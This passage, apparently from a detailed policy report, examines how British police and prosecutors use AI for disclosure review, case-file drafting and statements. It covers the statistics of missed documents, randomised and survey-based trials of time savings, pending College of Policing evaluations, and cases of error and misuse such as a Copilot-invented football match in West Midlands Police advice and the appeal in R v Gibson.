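| 10,000 | 10 | Below 0.01% | 167 hours |

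If officers read 1,000 discards and find nothing relevant, up to three in a thousand discards could still be relevant, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that upper limit, the software would have missed nearly 12,000 relevant documents and recall would be only 75 per cent. If officers read 10,000 discards and find ten relevant documents, their best estimate is about 3,900 missed documents, with a range from 1,900 to 7,200. Recall is then between 83 and 95 per cent, which is precise enough for a judge to consider.

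Sampling works less well for the documents that matter most to the defence. Suppose that only 400 of the 40,000 relevant documents meet the legal test for disclosure, and that the software again misses a tenth of them. A sample of 10,000 discarded documents then has a 90 per cent chance of containing none of the 40 it missed. If only one discarded document would clear the accused, the sample has about a one in 400 chance of including it. A good result shows that the search works in general, but gives little protection against losing a rare and decisive document.

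Missed documents are more likely to be just below the point where officers stopped reading, so officers can sample more heavily there. A separate sample of the files that the software couldn't process might have exposed the SFO's formatting problem earlier. Officers can also read further down the list, but if raising recall to 98 per cent reduced precision to 10 per cent, they would have to read 392,000 documents, more than five times as many as before, to find another 3,200 relevant ones.

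People miss documents too, especially after several weeks of reading. A fair test would compare what experienced officers and the software each miss when they review the same collection separately. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for a tool that British police use. The government has left it to a new forum to agree measures of accuracy.

### What a summary leaves out

Once officers have found the relevant documents, they still have to describe the unused ones on a schedule. Agencies are trying two ways to speed this up.

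The simpler method uses ordinary software, not AI, to copy each file's metadata, such as the author, date, recipients and subject line, into a list. In one SFO fraud case with about 8.5 million documents, the search terms produced more than 140,000 hits. Fisher writes that describing that many items by hand could take years, while software can extract their metadata in a few hours at most. Software that only copies these details won't invent any, but a prosecutor can't learn much about a document from a subject line such as "Re: Friday".

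The more ambitious method is to have a language model write the descriptions. The software gives the model the text of a document and an instruction, such as to describe it in two sentences for a prosecutor. If a document is too long for the model to handle at once, the software may divide it, summarise each part and then summarise those summaries, in which case any detail left out of an early summary will also be missing from the final one.

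HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, has piloted this method on some of its cases. Fisher knew what it could do but remained wary of invented content. He also thought that a person with wider knowledge of a case might notice an important detail that a model would miss. He warned against schedules that accidentally hide information from the defence.

Suppose a model summarises 300 messages between the two men in the assault case as "The men discuss football, money and meeting at the pub on Friday." The summary is accurate but omits the threat, so the prosecutor has no reason to open the messages. A person checking the summary against the original can spot an invented fact fairly easily, but has to read the original in full to notice an omission, which is the work the force bought the software to avoid.

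A force could tell the model to list anything that might help the accused, which should reduce such omissions. But Eddison-Cook points out that a language model's output can change considerably with the wording of the instruction. Two forces that worded it differently could use the same model on data from the same phone and give prosecutors different schedules.

There is very little public evidence on the accuracy of these summaries. No results from the HM Revenue and Customs pilots appear to be available. In his review of the criminal courts, Sir Brian Leveson recommended using AI summaries for disclosure schedules, but only after successful pilots and a positive evaluation. The Home Office accepted this with modifications and promised to validate the tools in operational conditions before wider use. Yet on the same day the UK government announced that PoliceAI would pilot automatic summaries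 "with a view to scaling across all police forces in 2027".

*Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) reports that forces had to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements. The pause makes the timetable look more ambitious.

In a useful evaluation, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would read a sample of documents in full and list the facts they each need. Testers could then count how many of those facts the summary tool left out or distorted, and how many statements it made up. They would need to report results separately for facts that help the defence, because such facts are rare and a tool could miss most of them and still have an excellent average.

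### Fisher's review and the July 2026 response

Fisher began work in late 2023, consulted more than 200 people and published 45 recommendations in March 2025. On 26 January 2026, the day of the police white paper, ministers told Parliament that three departments had been working on a joint reply (UK Parliament, *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review*, 2026). The government published the reply on 14 July, with its answers to Leveson's recommendations on disclosure.

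The most important change is to the code of practice. Fisher wanted the code to make clear that police have no duty to review every item by hand, and that both officers and prosecutors may use technology to find material that could meet the disclosure test. The Home Office agreed, describing the technology as an aid and "not a substitute for legal duties or professional judgment". The announcement called this "legislating", but the detailed response commits the government only to updating the code issued under the 1996 Act, and the disclosure test stays the same.

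Eddison-Cook calls this the first official approval for the prosecution to identify material "without any human review". That is a little strong, since the Court of Appeal had already accepted search tools and sampling, and the government still expects people to make the decisions. But he is right that, in practice, a person may never read a document ranked near the bottom, and the code will openly allow that.

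The table sets out the main proposals on technology and the work that remained after the July response.

| Proposal | Decision in July 2026 | Still to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted review of material | Agreed | Amend the code of practice |
| AI-written schedules and summaries | Accepted with changes | Run and evaluate pilots |
| Metadata schedules | Agreed | Amend the code and write guidance |
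| Protocol on the ethical use of AI | Agreed | Develop it from an existing procedure between police and the CPS |
| National governance forum | Agreed with changes | Map existing groups, then settle terms and members |
| Intensive Disclosure Regime | Promise to explore a pilot | Decide whether to hold one, and for which cases |
| Details of the prosecution's technology for the defence | Accepted in principle | Decide what prosecutors must reveal |

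The amended code had not appeared by early December. The Crown Prosecution Service said in its charging guidance of 17 November that it could not introduce a separate reform, lighter disclosure requirements in magistrates' courts, until the code was changed. The summary pilots are due to run during 2026-27 whether or not the code is ready. Eddison-Cook expects lawyers to encounter these tools in live cases well before the government finishes the rules for them.

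The Intensive Disclosure Regime is Fisher's plan for the most serious and complex Crown Court cases. Once a judge had placed a case in the regime, the prosecution would have to give the court full details of how it had set up and used its technology. The defence would have to reply in writing, identifying the issues for trial and saying whether it accepted the search methods. About four weeks later, according to New Law Journal's *Disclosure recommendations for data-heavy cases*, the judge would hold a hearing on disclosure. The judge could then settle disputes about the searches and decide what information the defence should have about the software, or possibly what access to it.

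Fisher and Leveson defined the eligible cases differently. The government wants to know whether the regime would save time and what it would cost before deciding whether to adopt it. It plans to study similar measures already in use at Southwark Crown Court.

The governance forum is at an even earlier stage. The Home Office wants one forum with two groups. The first, for police and other operational bodies, would discuss standards for setting up tools and ways to assess performance. A wider group would add judges and defence representatives to promote a shared understanding of how the tools work. Under this plan, defence lawyers could question the standards but would not take part in the agencies' first discussions of them. The July announcement listed police, judges, prosecutors and government as members, but not the defence.

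### Objections from the defence

Eddison-Cook, an associate at the law firm Peters & Peters, welcomes the defence's place in the forum but thinks the reforms leave serious gaps. He argues that disclosure exists to test whether the prosecution's account is complete and fair. His most basic objection is that, if nobody has to check by hand what the software discards, this test becomes weaker where missed evidence is hardest to detect.

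The Home Office replies that investigators risk being overwhelmed without technology, and that faster review would get relevant material to the defence sooner. Fisher considers it inconceivable that the SFO's 48-million-document case could be accurately reviewed and scheduled by hand. The Home Office's answer is convincing for cases of that size, because the realistic alternative is a keyword search, which also leaves most documents unread and may well miss more.

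The argument is less convincing for the phone in the assault case. An officer spending ten seconds on each message could read all 40,000 in about 15 working days. That is a lot of time for an assault that broke one tooth, but it is possible. Fisher's proposed wording for the code refers to cases with "a large volume of material" without giving a number, so police and defence lawyers may disagree about whether an ordinary phone download qualifies.

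Defence lawyers also have less access to the technology. To challenge a search, they may need to know how developers trained the model, what instructions officers gave it and where a person took over. A firm that depends on legal aid may lack the software, expertise or money to find out. Fisher recommended giving defence firms licensed access to the tools that investigating agencies buy. The Home Office has left the question of access in complex cases to its possible pilot of the Intensive Disclosure Regime.

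Another option would be to let the defence search the material itself. Fisher considered giving defendants access to all unused material, which lawyers call handing over "the keys to the warehouse". He rejected this because it would need a different philosophy of justice, new data protection rules and much more public money. But he proposed letting prosecutors, in cases with a single defendant, return copies of material that the defendant had previously owned or controlled. The Home Office rejected this proposal in its current form. It argued that copying a whole device would conflict with the police's duty to extract only what they need, and would add to existing backlogs.

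The threat in the assault case was on the accused's own phone, so he may remember it and tell his solicitor the date. He can't do that with messages the injured man sent to other people, and depends entirely on the police search to find them.

That makes the third complaint, the lack of any right to inspect the search, the most serious. Fisher recommended that an officer in each Crown Court case certify the steps taken to configure the software correctly and use it competently. The Home Office resisted after operational bodies raised concerns, and prefers organisation-wide checks. There is some sense in this, since a constable can't vouch for the inner workings of a commercial product. But a general check won't reveal that someone entered the wrong dates in a particular case.

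Leveson recommended letting the defence propose search terms for the unused material and see the results, with a judge deciding any dispute. The government accepted the principle, according to Eddison-Cook, but has not worked out how it would apply to AI. Defendants who have served a defence statement can already ask a judge to order disclosure under section 8 of the 1996 Act. But they must show reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution holds material it should have disclosed, which is difficult when neither side has read it.

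The police and the SFO gave their views in the July announcement, three weeks before Eddison-Cook's article. Tim De Meyer, the chief constable who leads on disclosure for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said good disclosure was essential for a fair trial and that safe, responsible use of technology could make it more efficient and effective. Alex Murray of PoliceAI promised rigorous testing and said the aim was not to replace people. Neither gave a figure for how much relevant material the tools miss.

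Graham McNulty, the SFO's director, came closer to meeting the objection by welcoming the possible pilot of the Intensive Disclosure Regime, under which his own prosecutors would have to explain and defend their search methods to a judge. But the regime would not reach most defendants, because Fisher designed it for a small number of Crown Court cases and about 95 per cent of criminal cases finish in the magistrates' courts. The experts in Law360's *AI Disclosure Reforms May Shift UK Fraud Fight Tactics* expect AI to ease the burden on investigators of economic crime but also to change what they and defence lawyers dispute.

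Eddison-Cook proposes adding independent technical scrutiny and discusses three ways to provide it. A statutory regulator would be independent but slow to set up and slow to adapt to new technology. A single expert appointed jointly by both sides could examine the search in a particular case, but at considerable public cost. Private companies could supply expertise fastest, but some also sell review tools to the agencies they would be checking.

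Prosecutors could meet part of the complaint with less work by stating in the Disclosure Management Document how many files the software searched, how many it couldn't read, where officers stopped reading, and how many relevant documents they found in a random sample of the files they hadn't read. The Home Office has agreed in principle that the document should cover the technology and the checks on it, but has not decided which details to require.

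## Trials that measured officers' time

Police forces often announce the time an AI tool could save as a yearly total. Humberside Police tested Cecil, an assistant that advises officers on procedure, and estimated that it could save more than 23,000 officer hours a year, according to BetaNews' *UK police trial AI system to support frontline officers with procedural advice*. The estimate is a projection from a pilot to a full year, not a count of hours saved, much as the Home Office reached six million hours by projecting pilots onto a budget.

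To measure time saved, a trial needs a comparison group of officers who do the same work in the same weeks without the tool. Ideally, researchers assign officers to the two groups at random. Without a comparison group, the force may credit the software with time saved by some other change. In PoliceAI's pilots, for example, a before-and-after comparison would count any time saved by the CPS's new charging guidance as a saving from AI.

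A trial should also record how long tasks take instead of asking officers to remember. To say how much time a tool saved, an officer has to recall how long the job took and guess how long it would have taken without the tool. A records system can log when the officer opened and submitted a document.

A trial also has to count the time officers spend checking and correcting a document until it is fit to use. Suppose software drafts the doorman's statement in the pub assault case and saves the officer 20 minutes of writing. Checking the draft takes 12 minutes, which reduces the saving to eight. If one draft in 20 goes badly wrong and takes an hour to correct, that adds an average of three minutes a statement, and the saving falls to five minutes.

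An officer describing a typical statement would truthfully report a saving of eight minutes, or 20 if she forgot to count the time spent checking it. A small trial could also miss the bad drafts, because even if one draft in 20 goes wrong, a sample of ten has a 60 per cent chance of including none. If one in seven went wrong, officers would lose more time than they saved.

### A randomised trial in New Hampshire

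The most careful published test of AI-drafted police reports seems to be one that began in May 2024 in Manchester, New Hampshire, a city of about 115,000 people. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) describe randomly assigning 42 of 85 patrol officers to use Draft One, a product of Axon, the dominant American supplier of police body cameras. The other 43 wrote reports as usual.

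Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's camera, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in missing details, corrects the draft and signs it. Axon says the software can also insert deliberate mistakes for the officer to find, which should encourage careful reading but presumably makes the review take longer.

The researchers timed 755 reports, from when an officer opened a new one in the department's records system to when they sent it for review. This time included checking the draft and filling in the rest of the form. The researchers registered their method of analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose one based on the results it gave.

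The researchers found no significant time saving. In the main analysis, officers with AI were about 30 minutes faster on average, but the margin of error ran from 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower. The range was wide because a few reports stayed open for a very long time, perhaps while officers answered other calls or went off shift. When the researchers left out the 5 per cent of reports that stayed open longest, the AI group was about three minutes slower, with a margin from four minutes faster to ten minutes slower. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no significant effect.

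These results are hard to reconcile with Axon's publicity, which quoted an officer's claim of an 82 per cent saving. A report took 47 minutes once the longest were excluded, so that saving would be nearly 39 minutes. The results don't rule out a saving of three or four minutes. Adams and colleagues calculated that they needed 351 reports in each group to detect a saving of ten minutes. By the same formula, detecting a saving of five minutes takes about 1,400 in each group. PoliceAI's pilots, in up to ten forces, could easily collect that many.

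Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, so Draft One could save them less writing. The narrative is also only part of a report. Officers typically make a separate entry for every person they spoke to and every item they collected, and Draft One did not produce these entries. In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, Barter, a lieutenant in the department, said that checking and correcting the drafts probably took time as well.

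The trial covered one department during an unsettled period. Every shift had a new commander, and a police shooting took up much of the department's time in the last week. Officers learned the software from a 17-minute video. GPT-4 is an old model, and its successors may write narratives that need less correction, but that wouldn't shorten the data entry. There seems to be no later randomised trial that timed officers using newer software.

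Police in Anchorage, Alaska, reached a similar conclusion without a randomised trial. They tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, the deputy chief said that the time officers spent reviewing the drafts cut into the time they saved by generating them.

### Feeling faster

*Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) surveyed officers who had taken part in the Manchester trial after it ended. Of those who had used the software, 48 per cent said it saved them time. But their views on how much such a tool improved speed, quality or usefulness did not differ significantly from those of officers who had not used it in the trial. This suggests that many of the answers reflected expectations more than experience.

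Barter's explanation is that the software spares officers some of the thinking, which he told Proof News "feels like time savings". Starting from a draft is probably less tiring than starting from a blank page, and a force might reasonably pay for that even though it doesn't gain any hours.

Police departments and suppliers report much larger savings than any in the trial. The 82 per cent figure came from officers in Fort Collins, Colorado. Yet KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported in 2024 that the same department's reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without, a saving of 65 per cent. Axon told Proof News that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes across 100,000 reports in its first year, or 22 minutes per report.

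Researchers who built a different drafting system got almost the same answer by asking officers. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) gives the average of the officers' estimates as a saving of 21.93 minutes a report, or 41.81 per cent of the usual writing time. This implies that a report normally takes about 52 minutes, close to the average of 55 in Manchester's older records. So for reports of roughly the same length, officers estimated a saving of about 22 minutes, while computer timestamps showed no reliable saving. Differences in the software and the departments may explain part of the gap.

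AI has saved measurable time in other jobs. Adams, in remarks that the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, published, cites a 2026 study of software that writes up doctors' consultations. The software saved doctors about 13 minutes in every eight hours of scheduled appointments, or 2.7 per cent, but it didn't reduce their work after hours, and they had volunteered to use it. The Home Office's six million hours equal 2.3 per cent of all police officers' working time, so the total isn't absurd. But officers across the whole country, including those who never asked for the software, would have to save that much after the time they spend checking its output.

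### Whether the reports improved

The Manchester trial timed officers only until they submitted a report. If AI improved the reports, supervisors might return fewer of them, which would save the department time later. Adams and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, and supervisors in the later survey thought that reports had improved.

In a blind test in 2026, Adams et al. showed 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 experienced supervisors, who did not know which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors approved about 22 per cent of the reports, whether or not officers had used AI. This matches earlier estimates of how often supervisors approve a report the first time it is submitted. On these figures, Draft One would not have reduced the number of reports that supervisors send back.

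Overall quality scores didn't differ reliably between the AI-assisted reports and the others, but the reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. Adams told the ACLU that the difference in accuracy would move an average report from the 50th to the 36th percentile. Only 20 of the 80 reports involved AI, and the reviewers scored six qualities, so one of the scores could easily have differed by chance. All six were lower for the AI-assisted reports, but they aren't independent evidence, because a reviewer who dislikes a report tends to mark it down on everything.

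The test shows why supervisors' impressions are poor evidence. Supervisors in Manchester thought reports had become better and more complete, but the blind reviewers saw no overall improvement and couldn't tell which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect from software that works only from sound, but approved them just as often as the others.

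### American reports and English case files

An American police report is mainly an officer's own account. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, Draft One and similar products describe what a particular officer did and observed. That officer has to review the draft and, according to the COPS Office, the part of the US Justice Department that supports local policing, vouches for its accuracy by signing it. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) points out that the report is often the only official record of an incident and that it influences decisions about pretrial detention and plea bargains.

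The nearest English equivalent is the statement each officer writes about the arrest outside the pub. The doorman's statement is different because it has to give his evidence in his own words, as if he were speaking in court, and he has to sign it. Both he and an officer therefore need to check an AI draft, but the force doesn't record his time because he isn't a police employee.

Nobody in the Manchester trial timed officers on the rest of the work in an English case file, such as redacting video, summarising a suspect's interview or listing 40,000 phone messages. AI could save much more time on those jobs than on a short narrative, because they involve more text and less form-filling. It could also save less, if checking for omissions means reading everything again. The American results can't show which is right, but they do show how unreliable officers' estimates can be.

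Hertfordshire's pilot of ADA, the tool that drafts witness statements, was closer to English casework but produced no reliable measure of the time saved. The force had paused the project by the time Walley and Glasspoole-Bird evaluated it between December 2024 and March 2025. They had total call times for video interviews with and without ADA, but too few ADA cases to judge how much time it saved on writing, so they relied on what officers told them.

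Officers disagreed about whether ADA saved time. One, who has dyslexia, described the saving as "huge". Another found that repairing disjointed statements took longer than writing them from scratch would have, especially in cases with a complicated timeline. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that extra quality checks cancelled out some of the gains. Adams says in his remarks to the ACLU that they found an increase of 18.5 minutes per incident. The small sample makes both that figure and any claim that ADA saved time uncertain.

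ADA also changed how officers interviewed people. The software couldn't use the video, so officers had to describe a victim's bruises aloud or ask her to list her injuries. One officer began asking questions in the order of the finished statement. This reduced the editing, but colleagues worried that interviews would become robotic and that officers would learn less from them. Timing only the editing would miss these changes, so a fair trial would time the whole process, from the start of the call to the witness's signature, and check whether the statement still contained everything that mattered.

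### Copilot in the civil service

PoliceAI is exploring how police could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which some officers have already misused. In a large civil service trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024, the British government gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, including the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 working days a year.

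Those minutes come from a survey near the end of the trial, not from recorded times. The survey asked staff to choose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. There was no comparison group. The Government Digital Service itself warned readers to consider self-reported savings alongside other research on how reliable such figures are.

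Survey respondents were probably keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. Only 7,115 of the 20,000 licence holders replied, and just 2 per cent of those who did had never used Copilot. In any 30-day period, around a fifth of all licence holders didn't use it. If those people rarely answered the survey, the average across all licence holders was below 26 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, studied its own staff more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), its analysts asked 1,000 licence holders to keep a diary for a week and received 300 usable ones. For each task, staff recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. The diaries still relied on guesses, but the analysts corrected for two common ways of exaggerating a saving. They counted the time as lost if someone didn't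 use what Copilot produced or did a task only because Copilot was available.

The correction cut the average saving on summarising research from 1.6 hours a task to 0.8, and on data analysis from two hours to 0.6. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour, because people often made pictures that they didn't need or didn't use. A police force could apply the same correction to an AI summary that an officer reads and then rewrites.

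The analysts also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. A second analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. The table compares the time savings in these tasks with those in the corrected diaries.

| Task | Saving in the diaries | Saving when observed | Accuracy out of 5, with and without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 48 minutes | 29 minutes | 4 and 2.5 |
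| Writing an email | 12 minutes | 13 seconds | 4.3 and 4 |
| Making slides | None | 8 minutes | 1.5 and 5 |
| Analysing data | 36 minutes | 4 minutes lost | 1.5 and 2.7 |

With so few people, one slow typist could change a whole row. The diary tasks were also people's real work, which may have been longer than the short exercises. Even so, people using Copilot wrote summaries faster and more accurately. A trial has to measure quality as well as time. People with Copilot finished their slides eight minutes sooner, but the slides were so inaccurate that somebody would have had to redo much of the work. Similarly, halving the time it takes to summarise a phone download would not help if the summary left out the threat.

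The department's usage data are another reason to doubt the 26 minutes. Its average licence holder used Copilot 72 times in 63 working days, or a little more than once a day. To save 26 minutes a day at that rate, each use would have to save about 23 minutes, which a meeting summary might do but tidying up an email won't.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had made its staff more productive. A handful of colleagues without Copilot licences hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had them. The department hadn't made productivity in this sense a key aim and collected little data on it, so the finding doesn't count strongly against Copilot.

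A separate government trial of AI assistants for programmers reported a larger saving, 56 minutes a day. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* also reports the trial's own warnings that people may have counted the same minutes under more than one task and that optimism may have led them to overestimate.

### The College of Policing's evaluations

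Three evaluations by the College of Policing should help fill the gap in British police evidence. All three were due to finish by the end of June 2026, but the College did not appear to have published any results by early December.

The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* covers CoPA, an assistant that answers questions using material from the College, the CPS and the government's website. CoPA doesn't draft case files, so any saving would come mainly from less time spent looking things up. Greater Manchester Police and British Transport Police piloted it. The evaluation, which the consultancy Crest Advisory worked on, ran from July 2025 to March 2026.

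The evaluators planned to compare the accuracy, abilities and cost of several assistants, and to study how the two forces introduced CoPA. They also planned to choose uses whose effects they could measure, and to weigh the benefits against the cost. In the published plan, they didn't give a number of officers or commit to a comparison group, because they were to choose their methods after agreeing what CoPA should change. The outside partner's role is important because the College's Centre for Police Productivity also developed CoPA.

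Tools that process and link digital evidence are closer to the work of a case file. The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools*, again with Crest Advisory, was due to run from January to April 2026. The reviewers planned to gather forces' existing evaluations, compare what the tools do and cost, study how a small group of forces use them, and propose ways to measure their effects later. The review isn't a trial of time savings. In early June, the College's project page still listed those forces as not yet chosen, though the page may have been out of date.

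The College of Policing says most of the forces' own evaluations suggest that these tools improve productivity, but that more robust studies are needed before wider adoption. It also tells forces in its guidance that a product they hope to see in national use "will almost certainly need independent evaluation". PoliceAI, which belongs to the College, plans to give all forces its digital evidence tools in 2027. To follow that advice, it would need an independent evaluation of the current pilots.

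The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI enhanced supervision of stop and search* has the strongest design. Sergeants have to check that constables had reasonable grounds for each search. When inspectors examined 9,378 records in 2021, 14 per cent did not contain enough to justify the search, and another 22 per cent were weak. British Transport Police built software that reviews the written grounds and suggests feedback. Six forces tried it between October 2025 and January 2026, giving it to sergeants in some areas but not others.

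The evaluators planned to compare how results changed in the two sets of areas, so that they wouldn't credit the software if, for example, a national campaign improved records everywhere. They also planned to use police data to see whether fewer searches had weak grounds, so the evaluation could show whether the sergeants' checks had become better as well as quicker. The evaluation is weaker on time, which the sergeants were to report in a survey. The Manchester officers' answers are a good reason to read the time result more cautiously than the rest.

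### What happened to the time

Most of the evidence on how people used the time they saved comes from their own accounts. In the cross-government Copilot trial, more than 70 per cent of users agreed that the tool had reduced routine work and given them more time for strategic activities. In interviews at the Department for Business and Trade, some staff said they spent longer on policy work. Others said they went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime.

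In Hertfordshire, one officer thought that ADA would let them take more statements in a day, but only up to a point, because dealing with one domestic abuse case after another is emotionally straining. Another officer, freed from note-taking, looked up a victim's history during the call and asked about earlier incidents. This could improve the statement without shortening the call, and a trial that measured only time would miss that benefit.

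Neither the Manchester trial nor the Copilot trials measured whether suspects were charged sooner. Faster writing doesn't necessarily lead to an earlier charge. If the file in the assault case is waiting six weeks for a digital unit to download a phone, saving five minutes on the doorman's statement won't shorten the wait. Software that searched the phone faster might, if the search was causing the delay rather than the queue for the download. To find out whether software speeds up charging, a trial would need to record the days from arrest to charging decision and how often prosecutors sent files back for more work.

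Avon and Somerset Police tried a simpler technology than AI, responding to some reports with a secure video call instead of a visit. The College of Policing's *Police video response provides faster and better investigations* reports that the average response time fell by 78.6 hours and that the investigations scored 10.8 per cent higher on a combined measure of quality.

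## Errors and misuse in real cases

The time trials covered officers who used software as intended, but an officer on a real case can also misuse it. In the assault outside the pub, Copilot might add a previous conviction for violence that the suspect doesn't have, and the officer might leave it in. The officer might tell the software to make the doorman's statement sound as damning as possible without changing any facts. The officer might also ask it whether the claim of self-defence is worth looking into, then copy the answer into the file as his own reasoning.

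Similar problems have come up in Britain. West Midlands Police gave a council's safety advisers an invented fact. In a case that reached the Court of Appeal, an officer slanted a victim's statement. The police watchdog is investigating an allegation that a Derbyshire detective used Copilot to make decisions.

### The football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised against letting supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, attend a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November. The advice went to the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safety conditions for large events. On 16 October the group decided that the visiting club should get no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing for a review on 24 October.

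In that report, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place. The Home Secretary had asked Sir Andy Cooke, then Chief Inspector of Constabulary, to examine the force's evidence. Cooke (2026) reported in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that someone in the force told his inspectors the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

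The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes how the force took six weeks from MPs' first questions to admit that it had used AI. In late November, The Sunday Times reported that Dutch police disputed parts of the force's evidence. On 1 December the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the committee that the match had come from "social media scraping" and not from AI. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January. Whoever used Copilot was not authorised to and did not initially tell Guildford, but others in the force knew about it by 6 January.

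The committee accepted that Guildford had not meant to mislead it but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". On 14 January Shabana Mahmood told Parliament that he no longer had her confidence and urged him to resign, according to AP's *UK government urges police official to quit*. By February he had left and the force had an acting chief constable. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the watchdog for England and Wales, opened an investigation in January into how officers gathered and presented the information.

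The advisers first saw the invented match in the written report, eight days after their original decision, although Sky News' *Derbyshire police officer investigated for using AI to 'create evidence'* (2026) later described the match as part of the police advice behind the ban. The advisers had the report when they reconsidered, and the ban stayed in place.

Copilot may also have played a part earlier. Cooke attributed only the match to it, but the Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that a Copilot query had also produced some of the claims about violence around Maccabi's game in Amsterdam in November 2024. The committee did not specify which claims came from AI, but some of the claims about Amsterdam were in a letter that the police commander sent to the advisory group on 10 October, before the ban. Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies in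 their spoken briefing on 16 October, but he assumed that the commanders had them in mind when they recommended the ban.

The table compares the invented match with some other errors in the written report.

| Claim in the police report | What inspectors found | Known source |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match | Copilot |
| 5,000 Dutch officers policed the Amsterdam match | Dutch police said 1,200 | Guildford called it a "professional assumption" |
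| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group | Not established |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver | Not established |

The errors about Amsterdam all exaggerate the disorder or the Maccabi fans' part in it. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, had influenced the police assessment. Officers already inclined to see a fixture as dangerous have little reason to question software that supplies more history about the club. AI therefore explains only part of what went wrong, and the force might well have recommended the same ban without it.

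The force's intelligence unit could have checked the report, but some of the material never went through the unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence on the match did not help write the report. A quick check of past results would have ruled out the West Ham match. The police also failed to redact sensitive intelligence from the report, which somebody then leaked to the press.

Absurd errors are easier to catch than plausible ones like the invented West Ham match, which had a believable opponent, competition and date. In Utah, drafting software picked up the soundtrack of a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that a police officer had turned into a frog, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). Someone spotted the mistake before the officer submitted the report.

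The West Midlands case did not involve a suspect or a court. A prosecutor reading an AI-written case summary would be somewhat better placed to spot an error than the safety advisers were, because the file also contains the statements behind the summary. But the committee thought even the advisers should have challenged the police more, since the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

### The pause on court statements

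In June 2026, Alex Murray of PoliceAI told several forces to stop using some commercial AI tools for criminal justice work. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* cites a Financial Times report that forces had begun using such tools for court statements and other tasks before anyone had fully assessed them. Murray said forces needed to slow down and that he had stepped in to halt some rollouts himself.

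PoliceAI does not appear to have published the instruction, so its scope is uncertain. Press accounts don't name the forces, and court statements are the only task they identify precisely. They describe the other tasks as "other criminal justice work", or as preparing court documents and handling evidence. IBTimes UK describes an order to forces across England and Wales, which is hard to reconcile with Murray's remark about intervening in some cases. Chief constables still decide which tools their forces use, and forces whose use of AI Murray didn't know about may not have stopped.

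On 25 August, Thorne still described the pause as current, and by early December there was no sign that anyone had lifted it. His article and later coverage discuss the June decision, not a second pause.

Murray did not want to halt all uses of AI. He still saw potential for it to analyse CCTV, process large amounts of digital evidence and spare officers from viewing distressing material in child abuse cases. Distinguishing these uses from court statements makes some sense, since an officer can watch a clip the software has found before relying on it, whereas a court statement is itself evidence. The government later announced approved pilots of evidence summaries in July.

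Murray says technology in the criminal justice system should be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt". A court applies that standard to guilt, after considering all the evidence together, and doesn't require it of every document. If the standard were applied literally to software, the transcription software in the York study would fail, and so, probably, would the summaries that police clerks type. PoliceAI has not published an error rate that a tool must achieve, so a force can't tell what would end the pause.

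Murray also said that all forces had a good policy on Copilot, including an instruction to check everything it produces. Someone could have caught the error about the West Ham match by following that instruction. But it does little to stop an officer who wants a slanted statement, because he will check the draft only against what he asked for.

### A statement designed to make a judge weep

On 22 September 2026, the Court of Appeal gave judgment in R v Gibson, a case in which an officer had used Copilot to write a victim personal statement. Victims make these statements to tell the court how a crime has affected them, and judges consider the statements when sentencing. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to offences including causing grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade, and had received 44 months in prison. He sought permission to appeal, complaining among other things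 that the prosecution had relied on a statement prepared with AI.

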